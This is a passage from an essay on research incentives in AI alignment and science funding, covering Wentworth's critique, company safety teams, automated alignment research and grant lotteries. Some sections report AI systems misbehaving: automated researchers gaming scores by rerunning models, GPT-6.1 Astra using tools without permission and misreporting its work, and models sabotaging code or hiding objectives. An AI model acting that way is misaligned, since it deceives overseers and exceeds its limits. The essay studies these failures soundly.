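With steady recruitment, a fifth of the researchers still work on hard problems, so a headcount would look less alarming. But almost none of them have worked on those problems for long. If hard problems take years to learn, losing experienced people may do more harm than having fewer researchers.

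Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, because many newcomers avoid hard problems before any funder has judged them. His third character, Carol, also starts by working on eliciting latent knowledge. She realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on those sensors. She has no idea where to begin, so she goes back to something easier. She may tell herself that the easier version will still help a little, or that future AI systems will solve the rest. More often, in Wentworth's view, she doesn't think about the harder problem again, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

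In the invented example, Carol's behaviour changes who joins. If 90 of every 100 newcomers choose the easy kind, the numbers level off at 450 for the easy kind and 12.5 for the other. The two mechanisms also call for different remedies. A longer grant might keep Alice working on her problem, but it would do little for Carol, who turned away before funding was a factor.

Wentworth suggests recruiting people with about as much technical knowledge as a physicist a few years past a doctorate. He thinks they are more likely to recognise some part of a hard problem and see how to start. He blames the shortage of such people on effective altruism student clubs, which he believes recruit mostly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. This part of his argument looks weak, because a reply from the MATS side put undergraduates at about 20% of fellows in recent rounds, and a later reviewer of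 the post also thought he was wrong about their technical background.

### When the easy problem is the right one

One of the post's later reviewers argued that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is sensible prioritisation. If a year on a hard problem has almost no chance of producing anything, and a year on an easier one will probably make today's systems somewhat safer, most people should choose the easier one. Wentworth would answer that no amount of such work helps if it doesn't address the decisive problem. The disagreement is partly about whether partial solutions accumulate, which depends on how AI develops. If the systems that matter most resemble today's, many of today's methods may also work on them.

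Alice may also have given up too soon. One critic of the post doubted that the known objections to her research direction are strong enough to rule it out, and suggested that people often stop at the first apparent obstacle. If so, the field does lose something when she leaves, but she leaves because of misplaced pessimism, and a funder could reasonably pay her to continue.

Other critics worry more about researchers who persist for too long. A theorist with no experiments to check her work against can spend years on elegant mathematics that turns out to be irrelevant to real AI systems. One of these critics guessed that this has done as much harm in alignment as chasing easy results, and pointed out that theorists' lists of the hard core problems conflict. Some theorists must therefore be working on the wrong problem.

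Theorists can catch some mistakes, since a proof can fail and a counterexample can quickly refute an idea. But they usually lack a way to check whether their assumptions fit the systems that companies will build.

Critics can also point to the history of AI. Language models grew out of neural network research, which linguists and computer scientists long dismissed as shallow pattern-matching that missed the true nature of language. A funder who supported only research on the supposed essence of language would have missed it. This is a reason to be less confident when calling a line of alignment work superficial, but it doesn't show that popular work is usually right. The research that mattered most wasn't fashionable at the time, and many academics also ignored or disliked the early papers on making language models larger.

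In the discussion of his post, Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but complained that in alignment the poor work is what spreads. He made an exception for interpretability, where he thought the pressures were less bad. He said interpretability might plausibly be on track to deal with the core problems if it had about ten times as long as the field seemed to have. This exception is large because interpretability is the biggest single topic in the conference count.

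A more favourable reviewer found Wentworth's account of streetlighting and flinching insightful, but thought researchers with good taste could do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming at one big problem. On this view, alignment should be a science of how AI systems work, and asking whether each project attacks the central problem may be the wrong test.

### What would test the argument

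Wentworth assumes that the field is misdirected and refers doubters to earlier essays. He also acknowledges that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on. Evidence that researchers who choose easy problems (his "Bobs") outlast those who try hard ones (his "Alices") would therefore support his account of how the field changes, but it would not show that the field is misdirected.

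Nobody seems to have published renewal rates by topic. The overall rate at MATS doesn't show whether renewal depends on topic. If 90% of fellows worked on easy problems and 87% of them got extensions, the overall rate would be about 80% even if only 20% of the other fellows got one. MATS has separate empirical and theory tracks, so it could publish the extension rate for each. A lower rate for theory fellows might only mean that they did worse work. Blind scores for the quality of each fellow's reasoning, whatever the result of the research, would help to check this.

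To test the story about Carol, a funder could choose newcomers by lottery and give half of them two years of funding with no milestones. If many more people in that half took on hard problems than in the other half, short funding would explain much of why researchers avoid those problems. If both halves chose the same topics, Wentworth's second mechanism or the mentors' choice of topics would look more important.

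It is harder to test whether the field is misdirected. Researchers with opposing views could write down now which results would count as progress on the decisive problems, and check in five years where those results came from. They might not agree on the list, but their disagreements would be more specific than they are today.

A recent grant shows that at least one funder will pay for theory. Coefficient has promised $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit founded by members of AISI's alignment team and of Timaeus, a small research nonprofit. Resolution wants theoretical reasons for confidence that an AI system will stay aligned in situations its developers can't control. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the funder confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. $52 million of the grant depends on successful hiring and on how much computing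 Resolution needs, so a lack of quick results wouldn't by itself cost it that money.

Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, several times as many as McAleese counted in agent foundations and theoretical safety together. The comparison is loose because Resolution's research will also include experiments and cover a wider range of topics.

This is hardly the case that worried Wentworth, however, because Resolution's founders already had strong records. Geoffrey Irving, who leads it, helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, and Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment. The founders don't plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, and they say that competing for experienced researchers may unintentionally reduce the openings for beginners. A newcomer like Alice, who understands well why her problem is hard but has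 nothing else to show, would still need somebody to take a chance on her.

Resolution also argues that AI systems can now do useful mathematical research. If so, a theorist might have results to show within months, which would weaken the selection against theorists. But theorists might also favour results that AI can prove and neglect questions that nobody has yet stated precisely.

### MIRI's withdrawal

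The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, pioneered agent foundations. McAleese lists its technical research, with 10 staff, as closed in 2024, and also lists MIRI as a non-technical advocacy group. MIRI left technical research as Alice did when she saw that she was stuck and went into governance. Longer grants might not have prevented MIRI's shift, because its leaders had become extremely pessimistic about solving the alignment problem at all.

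In the discussion of Wentworth's post, a researcher whom MIRI had once supported argued that MIRI's withdrawal discouraged others. MIRI was the best-known group in agent foundations, and when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. MIRI's pessimism also made it tempting to ignore the subject. If MIRI was right, nothing would help, so people might as well assume it was wrong and work on something else. The same researcher thought MIRI had made important progress but was badly organised and paid too little attention to earlier work by others, which suggests that its failure is weaker evidence against the approach than people assumed.

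McAleese's figures are consistent with this claim but don't prove it. MIRI had 10 researchers, while the three remaining agent foundations groups have 8 between them, and his list labels no organisation founded in 2024 or 2025 as agent foundations. But fewer people would also have entered the subject if they had independently reached MIRI's conclusion. Other organisations may have hired some of MIRI's staff, so the work may have shrunk less than the list suggests.

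The study of scientists' deaths found that outsiders moved into a star scientist's subfields after the star died. That finding may not carry over to agent foundations, because those stars hadn't declared their own subjects hopeless before they died, and they worked in a science where a newcomer could run an experiment and publish it. To find out whether MIRI put people off, someone could ask researchers who seriously considered agent foundations in those years why they chose something else.

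## Alignment research inside AI companies

Alignment researchers at AI companies avoid several of the pressures that students and grantees face. They have salaries, they can experiment on the most capable models, and they don't need conference papers to keep their jobs. But their employers sell AI systems and compete with one another, so company leaders have reason to favour alignment work that helps them release the next model, sell it or defend it to regulators.

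### What a release rewards

Some alignment work improves the product. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised the September 2026 model as the company's most aligned yet and told customers they could delegate tasks to it with more confidence. Interpretability may have commercial uses too. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that lenders can't use AI for some mortgage decisions because the law requires an explanation, and that Anthropic would try to sell interpretability to such industries. Companies have much less commercial incentive to work on failures that customers wouldn't notice, such as a model behaving well only until it has more power.

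Major releases also come with a safety report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users or behaves differently when it suspects a test. It includes tests by AISI and by Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models. These reports give staff a recurring deadline. Only work that is ready by launch can affect the release, which probably draws effort towards tests rather than theories that need years more work, though companies don't publish how their researchers divide their time.

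Reports can also make a company study risks that have little to do with sales. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) estimated that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. They wrote the report as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might later impose. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, independently reviewed the report.

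Companies control what their researchers publish, but they do publish unwelcome results. Anthropic's alignment articles include four case studies in which leading models, from several developers, sabotaged code, assisted fraud or misbehaved in other ways. Outsiders can't tell what a company has held back, and staff may not be free to say. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement that let the company take back their shares if they criticised it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that he hadn't known about this term, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that he would change it. While the term was in place, silence from former staff was poor evidence that they had no complaints.

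### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023, OpenAI said it would solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. It promised 20% of the computing power it had already secured to a new team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). The team would first build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use it to solve the rest, as the host explains in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

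As part of its promise, OpenAI said that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that it was solved. People could disagree about whether this standard had been met, but a company can't meet it by publishing many papers or declaring itself satisfied.

OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that its share, set through the company's quarterly budgets, never came close to 20%. Managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

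One of Kahn's sources said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised the team. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, the team would have been due 20 units over four years. OpenAI could have provided 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last without breaking its promise, so the team could hardly have proved a breach before 2027. If OpenAI's total computing power had grown tenfold, the 20 units would also have shrunk to only 2% of it.

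The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage started. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and staff forced the board to bring him back, while another said the team had lacked chips from the beginning. Company politics may therefore explain part of the shortage, but all the sources confirmed it existed.

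The four-year goal is not due until July 2027, but OpenAI doesn't write as if it is close to meeting it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* quotes a 2026 report on misalignment in which the company said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

### Anthropic's target for interpretability

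In the same April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He wanted it that soon because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He also made a more cautious forecast, betting strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. If Anthropic misses the 2027 target, it can still say the research is on the slower schedule he predicted.

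People may disagree about whether Anthropic has met the target. "By 2027" could mean the start of the year or the end, and nobody can calculate the share of a model's problems that a method detects without knowing how many problems there are. Researchers can estimate that share by planting faults. If they plant 20 and a team that doesn't know about them finds 15, the method has detected 75% of them. Anthropic did this on a small scale in its 2025 experiment, where three of four teams found a hidden objective. But faults that arise naturally may be harder to find than planted ones.

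Amodei said Anthropic had found over 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. That would put the share found at around 3%. A method could still catch most problems without identifying every concept if it could find the dangerous ones.

### Which theory of alignment a company adopts

John Wentworth, who argued that funders select researchers who work on easy problems, thinks companies select convenient theories in a similar way. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he imagines a chief executive who wants to build advanced AI before his rivals and also needs a safety strategy. The executive consults two experts. One thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with a race. The other's views, read generously, allow that racing is sometimes good. The executive adopts the second expert's theory, and the version that spreads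 through his company supports racing even more than the original did.

This can happen even if the chief executive is sincerely worried about safety, because he may find arguments more persuasive when they let him carry on.

OpenAI's record fits this account fairly well. Its 2023 plan relied on building more capable AI to do the alignment research. When Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for tight feedback loops and rigorous testing. Kahn describes this as putting much more emphasis on models under development than on theories about future ones. Both approaches let the company keep building AI. They may also be correct, and a company that chose its strategy purely on the evidence could have chosen the same one.

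Wentworth offers a thought experiment but no evidence about how any company chose its strategy. One of his harshest reviewers, who thought most of his post just expressed his taste in research, still agreed that AI companies have an incentive to believe alignment is easy.

However, when OpenAI announced its 2023 plan, it admitted that it had no way to control a superintelligent system and that such a system could cause human extinction, so companies have not simply adopted comforting theories. Wentworth could reply that a company can admit the danger and still race if it believes that safety research requires the newest models.

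Amodei's change of position is harder for Wentworth to explain. In April 2025, Amodei compared AI progress to a bus that people could steer but not stop. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that he and Altman called for slower development in September 2026. Calling for everyone to slow down disadvantages a company less than slowing down alone, but it is not what one would expect from the kind of chief executive Wentworth describes.

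### Whether solving a problem brings release closer

*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), by Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, argues that good alignment research could make the situation worse. A problem is legible if company leaders and officials can readily understand it and see that it is unsolved. Wei Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to release a system while such a problem remains open, so solving it brings the release forward and leaves less time for problems that leaders don't recognise. He concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

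Suppose, for example, that 100 researchers face legible problems that need 200 researcher-years of work and obscure ones that need 300. If the researchers split evenly, they finish the legible problems after four years, and the company then releases its system with a third of the work on the obscure problems still to do. If 40 work on the legible problems and 60 on the obscure ones, they finish both after five years.

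The most common objection is that companies don't wait for the legible problems to be solved before releasing a system. One reader pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after a public scandal over its chatbot's behaviour. Suppose the company in the example will release its system after three years whatever happens. Moving ten people from the legible problems to the obscure ones would then shift 30 researcher-years of work without delaying the release, so the choice depends only on which work is more valuable.

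Wei Dai replied that his argument still applies to problems that would stop a release, such as a model that helps people build biological weapons on request. This claim is easier to defend but covers much less of what company researchers do. Dai's post was partly a response to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic. Another reader expected Carlsmith to work on the document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave, and thought the company was very unlikely to delay a model because that document was poor. If so, improving the document makes the model safer without bringing the release forward.

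Solving a legible problem can also be necessary for solving an obscure one. Wei Dai attributes this argument to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who defended training models on human feedback as a step towards supervising systems that people can't easily check. Legible work can also support the case for delay, because officials have a reason for caution if researchers repeatedly try and fail to protect models against misuse.

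Another reader thought Wei Dai had the wrong mechanism. He saw a greater danger in methods that make the obscure problems worse than in false confidence. His main example was also training on human feedback. A model that learns to win people's approval might, for instance, learn to hide mistakes they would dislike.

Readers also complained that the post gave no example of an obscure problem. Wei Dai answered that most people would dismiss any example he gave, since these problems are hard to recognise, and he later published a list. The lack of examples was a weakness in the post, because a funder can't judge whether a problem is important from its obscurity. Several of his candidates are philosophical, and one critic thought most of them could wait until after people had built advanced AI, provided the AI let people correct it.

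### Automated researchers and ten measurable failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied problems about as well defined as alignment problems get. Working with Anthropic, they chose ten failures that already had public tests, including deception, flattery, power seeking and revealing private information. They then asked copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that would reduce each one.

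Five copies worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip and posted its score where the other copies could see it. For each test, the score was

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 40% to 85% has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so one weak result lowered the total sharply. If a method closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average would be 63%, but the geometric mean would be 43%.

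Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test that the automated researchers had not seen. The methods generally worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's chart for deception shows automated researchers closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%, but it compares the best automated methods with the average human one. The best automated method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. People had up to eight hours to write one proposal and couldn't revise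 it after seeing a score, whereas the automated result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison.

In a further experiment, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet was trying to raise the early version's score on the same audit that produced the 65%. The released model's training also had to address many problems that the audit didn't cover.

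The automated researchers mostly refined popular methods. In 98% of their proposals for reducing flattery, they suggested training the model on its own unflattering answers. When Chen and colleagues required them to use novel methods, the results in simulated conversations were much better for power seeking and worse for flattery. A monitor also found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by rerunning the same model to get a higher score by chance.

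### Failures that nobody can measure yet

The unseen tests are good evidence that the methods did more than teach models to pass particular tests. But each one measured the same failure as the tests used in the search, so they don't show whether a method that reduces deception also reduces other failures that nobody was looking for. A more informative experiment would train a model against eight failures and then measure the other two.

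Chen and colleagues note that fixing one failure can also make another worse. When Sonnet worked on Opus, they therefore rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten failures, but they acknowledge that this check can't cover failures that have no test. The title on Anthropic's blog was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, while the paper's title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

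Safety is harder to judge when no one can safely test a system by deploying it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that such a system is safe when it isn't, even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. Somebody has to judge from tests on weaker or contained models how the deployed system would behave, and people may be consistently bad at this. Training the AIs to win human approval would then concentrate their mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them.

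Many separate results can also give false confidence. Suppose five tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the model passes all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five have the same blind spots, the chance is still 1 in 5. Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs doing research to share more blind spots than human researchers do, because copies of a model have the same training.

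They acknowledge that their argument also applies to human research, and nobody has measured how much worse automated research would be. The argument is also no reason to reject Chen and colleagues' results, which rely on fixed tests instead of human judgement to avoid this problem.

Automation could help with the unmeasured problems. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150. A company could leave measurable failures to machines and move its staff to the unmeasured problems, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom suggested giving measured and unmeasured tasks to different workers. But it could also treat good scores as a sign that it needs fewer alignment researchers.

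### How OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies have an advantage over theorists because their systems are in use and sometimes fail in ways nobody predicted. After a security incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed the limits it had been given. It reported that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. A theorist could have warned of this failure in general terms but would have struggled to say how often it happened or whether a new training method had reduced it.

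This kind of learning works when a company can survive its mistakes and correct them. Bowkis and colleagues mainly object that a company may not get a second attempt with a sufficiently dangerous system.

Test results can also stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within its limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes used outside tools without permission, even when this could be unsafe, and described its actions less reliably. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off.

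OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra over safety failures is good evidence against the claim that companies release whatever they build. OpenAI gave up the planned launch on the eve of its developer conference, and its rival Anthropic released a new model the same day. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* also reports that a Senate hearing on rogue AI was due that week and that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to block new OpenAI models without outside safety checks. This political scrutiny may have given the test results more weight. The model also ignored its instructions and misreported its work, which paying customers would notice and few businesses want in an assistant.

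OpenAI kept the underlying model and planned to train it further with rewards for the right behaviour. On 17 November, seven weeks after shelving the earlier version, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models after another incident, but by the time of the release it had resumed training them without internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

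GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first public model that OpenAI rates "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI, and the company responded with more monitoring and stricter filters, as InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports. These measures limit the damage a model can do when it exceeds its instructions, but they don't make it less likely to exceed them.

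## Reforms and the evidence for them

Many of the incentives in universities and grant programmes come from rules that funders and journals can change. Some have changed them, and a few have measured the effects. Lotteries for awarding grants have had the most trials.

### Lotteries among fundable proposals

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals and the funder draws winners at random from some or all of the rest. This is meant to reduce the effect of reviewers' caution and save them the work of ranking proposals of nearly equal quality. Suppose a novel proposal scores 7.8 and ordinary ranking funds only proposals that score at least 8. If the funder instead draws 15 winners from the 30 proposals that score at least 7, the novel proposal's chance rises from zero to 50%, while a safe proposal that scores 9 drops from certain funding to 50%. A proposal that scores 6.8 because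 reviewers find it strange still has no chance, so a lottery removes only part of the penalty for novelty.

The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, compared a jury with a lottery in its programme for risky research, as Knoke describes in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*. From 2017, a jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round from a shortlist of 80 to 120. The foundation then put all the eligible proposals, including the jury's choices, into a drum and drew the same number. In both groups, 60% of projects led to publications. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) reports that the groups also had similar patents and later careers.

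This suggests that the jury's final ranking added little, but the groups were small. If each contained about 70 projects, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 16 percentage points. The share of projects that publish anything is also a poor measure of breakthroughs, which were the reason for funding risky research. In a survey, 84% of grantees thought the procedure encouraged risky applications, but they had all won grants.

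Since 2022, the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its small grants by lottery among the roughly 60% of applicants who pass a quality check. Applications rose from around 600 to over 1,100 in the most recent round, according to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...?*, compared the scheme with the academy's other fellowships and estimated that it gained about 500 applicants a year.

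Researchers respond to a lottery, but their response could defeat one of its purposes. If the academy had a fixed budget for 150 grants, researchers would write almost twice as many proposals, and the success rate would fall from 25% to 14%. Some might aim only to pass the quality check, because a better proposal would not improve their chances. The academy extended the trial to 2028 partly because it needs more time to learn what the research achieved.

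Lotteries may also make funding fairer, though the effect seems small. The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), a British public funder, found that white applicants' success rate was about 9 percentage points higher than other applicants' under its partial lottery. According to NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025), a more typical draw would have left a gap of about 12 points, so part of the improvement was luck.

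The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that tests ways of funding science, ran its own simulations and trials and concluded in *A year in metascience (2025)* that the evidence is too weak to call partial lotteries highly effective. Coe, in *Metascience comes of age*, gives the objection to such lotteries that if a funder ignores a difference of 0.2 marks, it is hard to say why it should not also ignore a difference of one mark or ten. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) similarly argues that a lottery among proposals above a threshold can fund a weaker proposal and reject a clearly stronger one.

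A funder can answer both objections by drawing lots only among proposals whose ranking depends on who reviews them. That might be a lot of proposals. In an Australian analysis that Wang (2026) cites in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have been rejected with different reviewers, and only 9% of all 2,705 applications would have been funded every time.

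One large German funder held its lottery first and sent only the winners to reviewers. *Lottery before peer review* estimates that this cost 68% less than conventional selection. The number of funded projects led by women rose by 23%. But reviewers made the final decision, so they could still mark a proposal down for its novelty.

### Golden tickets and applicants who review each other

A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has used such tickets since 2017. The US National Science Foundation, which announced a new Office of Metascience in September 2026, has proposed trials of them in its 2027 budget request.

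Wang tested the reasoning behind golden tickets on 10,625 papers that the machine learning conference ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. He compared rules for choosing which rejected papers to add if the conference had room for 10% more. One rule chose papers whose highest score was far above the next highest, after adjusting for the panel's average. Another chose those with the best average score. Papers chosen by average score later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations. Papers chosen for one unusually high score did about as well as a random draw, within a margin of five points.

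This counts against the idea that a lone enthusiast usually sees something the others miss. However, Wang could verify later citations for only 69.8% of the rejected papers, and giving a high score is not quite the same as using a golden ticket. A reviewer with only one ticket per round might save it for a proposal she has great confidence in, but she might also use it on a friend's proposal or trade it for a favour. If the decisive idea in a field earns few citations for years, a test based on citations would also undervalue the reviewer who recognised it.

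The UK Metascience Unit has also tried distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals. This addresses the shortage of reviewers because the number of reviewers grows with the number of proposals. Decisions came 53–65% faster than in typical calls. But in a survey that Coe reports, two thirds of applicants did not expect distributed review to give them suitable reviewers. Applicants also have an incentive to mark down their rivals.

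The trial also measured how consistent the scores were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Three reviewers reached 0.4 and nine reached 0.7. A standard formula for averaging independent opinions is

consistency = k × c / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

where k is the number of reviewers and c is the consistency of a single one. If c is 0.18, the formula gives 0.40 for three reviewers and 0.66 for nine, close to the trial's results. The improvement is therefore about what averaging alone would produce. It doesn't make the scores right, because nine reviewers who all dislike unusual ideas will also agree with each other.

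More trials are coming, and the unit has £49 million for 2026 to 2030, according to UKRI's *UK Metascience Unit*. Stafford (2026) describes an experiment in which agency staff predict which proposals are least likely to succeed, without affecting the decisions. These trials can show whether funders could save reviewers' time. To learn whether a reform helps solve a field's central problem, a funder would have to follow the projects for much longer and decide beforehand what counts as progress.

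### Which lotteries stop careless methods from spreading

In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, careless methods spread because the labs that published most founded the new labs. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) added grants to the simulation to find out whether funders could prevent this while hiring still rewarded publication. The journal later issued a *Correction to ‘Open science and modified funding lotteries’* (2019) because its staff had made changes to the text that altered its meaning.

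In the new version, a study costs one unit of money, so a lab that wins no grants soon stops work. In each round, ten randomly chosen labs apply for one grant.

When the funder chose the lab with the most publications, careless methods took over. A pure lottery only delayed this, because it treats careful and careless labs alike and so cannot counteract a hiring system that favours careless labs. Careful methods survived when the funder chose the lab with the lowest false-positive rate, especially if grants were small and labs had to win many of them.

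A lottery that excluded careless labs also worked. Even excluding only labs with false-positive rates of at least 30% often cut the share of false findings in the literature by 60%, compared with a pure lottery. Another successful rule gave about a fifth of the grants to the most rigorous labs and awarded the rest at random.

Open practices matter in the model because they change how much a lab gains by being careless. Let p be the share of negative results that journals publish, and r the share of wrong results that reviewers block. When a hypothesis is false, a lab that wrongly confirms it gets a paper with probability 1 − r. A lab that correctly rejects it gets one with probability p. On average, then, carelessness produces more papers as long as

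1 − r > p

The model's rules give the following numbers of papers per 100 studies, if a tenth of hypotheses are true and labs detect 80% of true effects:

| | Careful lab (5% false positives) | Careless lab (50% false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| No open practices | 12.5 | 53.0 |
| Journals publish half of negative results | 56.3 | 76.5 |
| Reviewers block 80% of wrong results | 8.9 | 17.0 |
| Both | 51.9 | 39.7 |

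The careful lab comes out ahead only when both practices are used. In the full simulation, each practice also had to be nearly perfect to work alone, but the two could work together at lower, though still high, levels. They often improved the published literature much more than they improved the labs, because reviewers kept many false findings from being published while careless labs went on producing them and founding new labs.

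The simulation probably makes these reforms look too effective, because careful work takes no extra time in this version. A real funder also cannot see a lab's false-positive rate and would have to rely on signs such as shared data or a plan registered in advance. Smaldino and colleagues warn that scientists could adopt such practices only for show. They also concede that very rigorous research can be uninteresting. The simulation treats every hypothesis as equally important, so it can't show whether any lottery would bring a field closer to solving its central problem.

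### Hiring without counts

A university that stopped counting papers would remove the main reason to split one paper into several. Two agreements encourage this. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which editors and publishers drafted in 2012, asks institutions not to judge scientists by the average citations of the journals they publish in. The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment, which began in Europe in 2022, goes further by having its members promise to rely mainly on expert judgement and give up inappropriate uses of publication-based measures such as the h-index. Members have five years to review their criteria, so the first have until 2027.

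Signing a reform pledge doesn't guarantee that a university will change how it assesses researchers, since a committee can remove the h-index from its forms and still look it up. A useful test would compare universities that changed their criteria in different years, checking whom they promoted and what those people went on to study. The Australian and Italian evidence gives some reason to expect a response, because researchers there changed their behaviour when counts were introduced. However, those changes were in how much they published and how they cited, so they don't show that new criteria would change what researchers study. Even a committee that reads three papers carefully instead of counting thirty may prefer polished papers on an easy question.

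Some funders now ask for a narrative CV, in which a researcher describes her contributions in prose. She can use it to explain why a hard project produced few papers, but the format also rewards good storytelling. DORA, the organisation behind the San Francisco Declaration, mentions a mentoring platform that teaches young researchers to write such CVs. The training helps people who lack a well-connected supervisor, but once everyone has learned the style, a moving account of a difficult problem may reflect little more than practice. Relying on expert judgement could also bring back the favouritism that publication counts were supposed to prevent.

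### Accepting a study before its results

In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the question and methods before the researcher collects any data. If the plan is good, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researcher follows the plan. This removes the reward for positive results and makes risky projects less dangerous for a career. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, scientists avoid risky projects because a failed project looks the same as idleness. A scientist with an approved plan and a published negative result can show that she did the work.

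In the earlier citation example, a safe project that fails 10% of the time averaged 9 citations, and a bold one that fails 60% of the time averaged 8. If a Registered Report turns each failure into a paper with 5 citations, the averages rise to 9.5 and 11, which gives a scientist who wants citations a reason to choose the bold project.

Registered Reports seem to reduce the bias towards positive results. In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. But researchers chose the format themselves, and many used it to repeat earlier studies, which may be more likely to produce negative results. The same year, Courtney Soderberg and colleagues had researchers rate Registered Reports and similar ordinary papers. The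 Registered Reports scored much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty. The novelty ratings ease the worry that the format makes research dull, but neither comparison followed scientists to see whether they took up harder problems.

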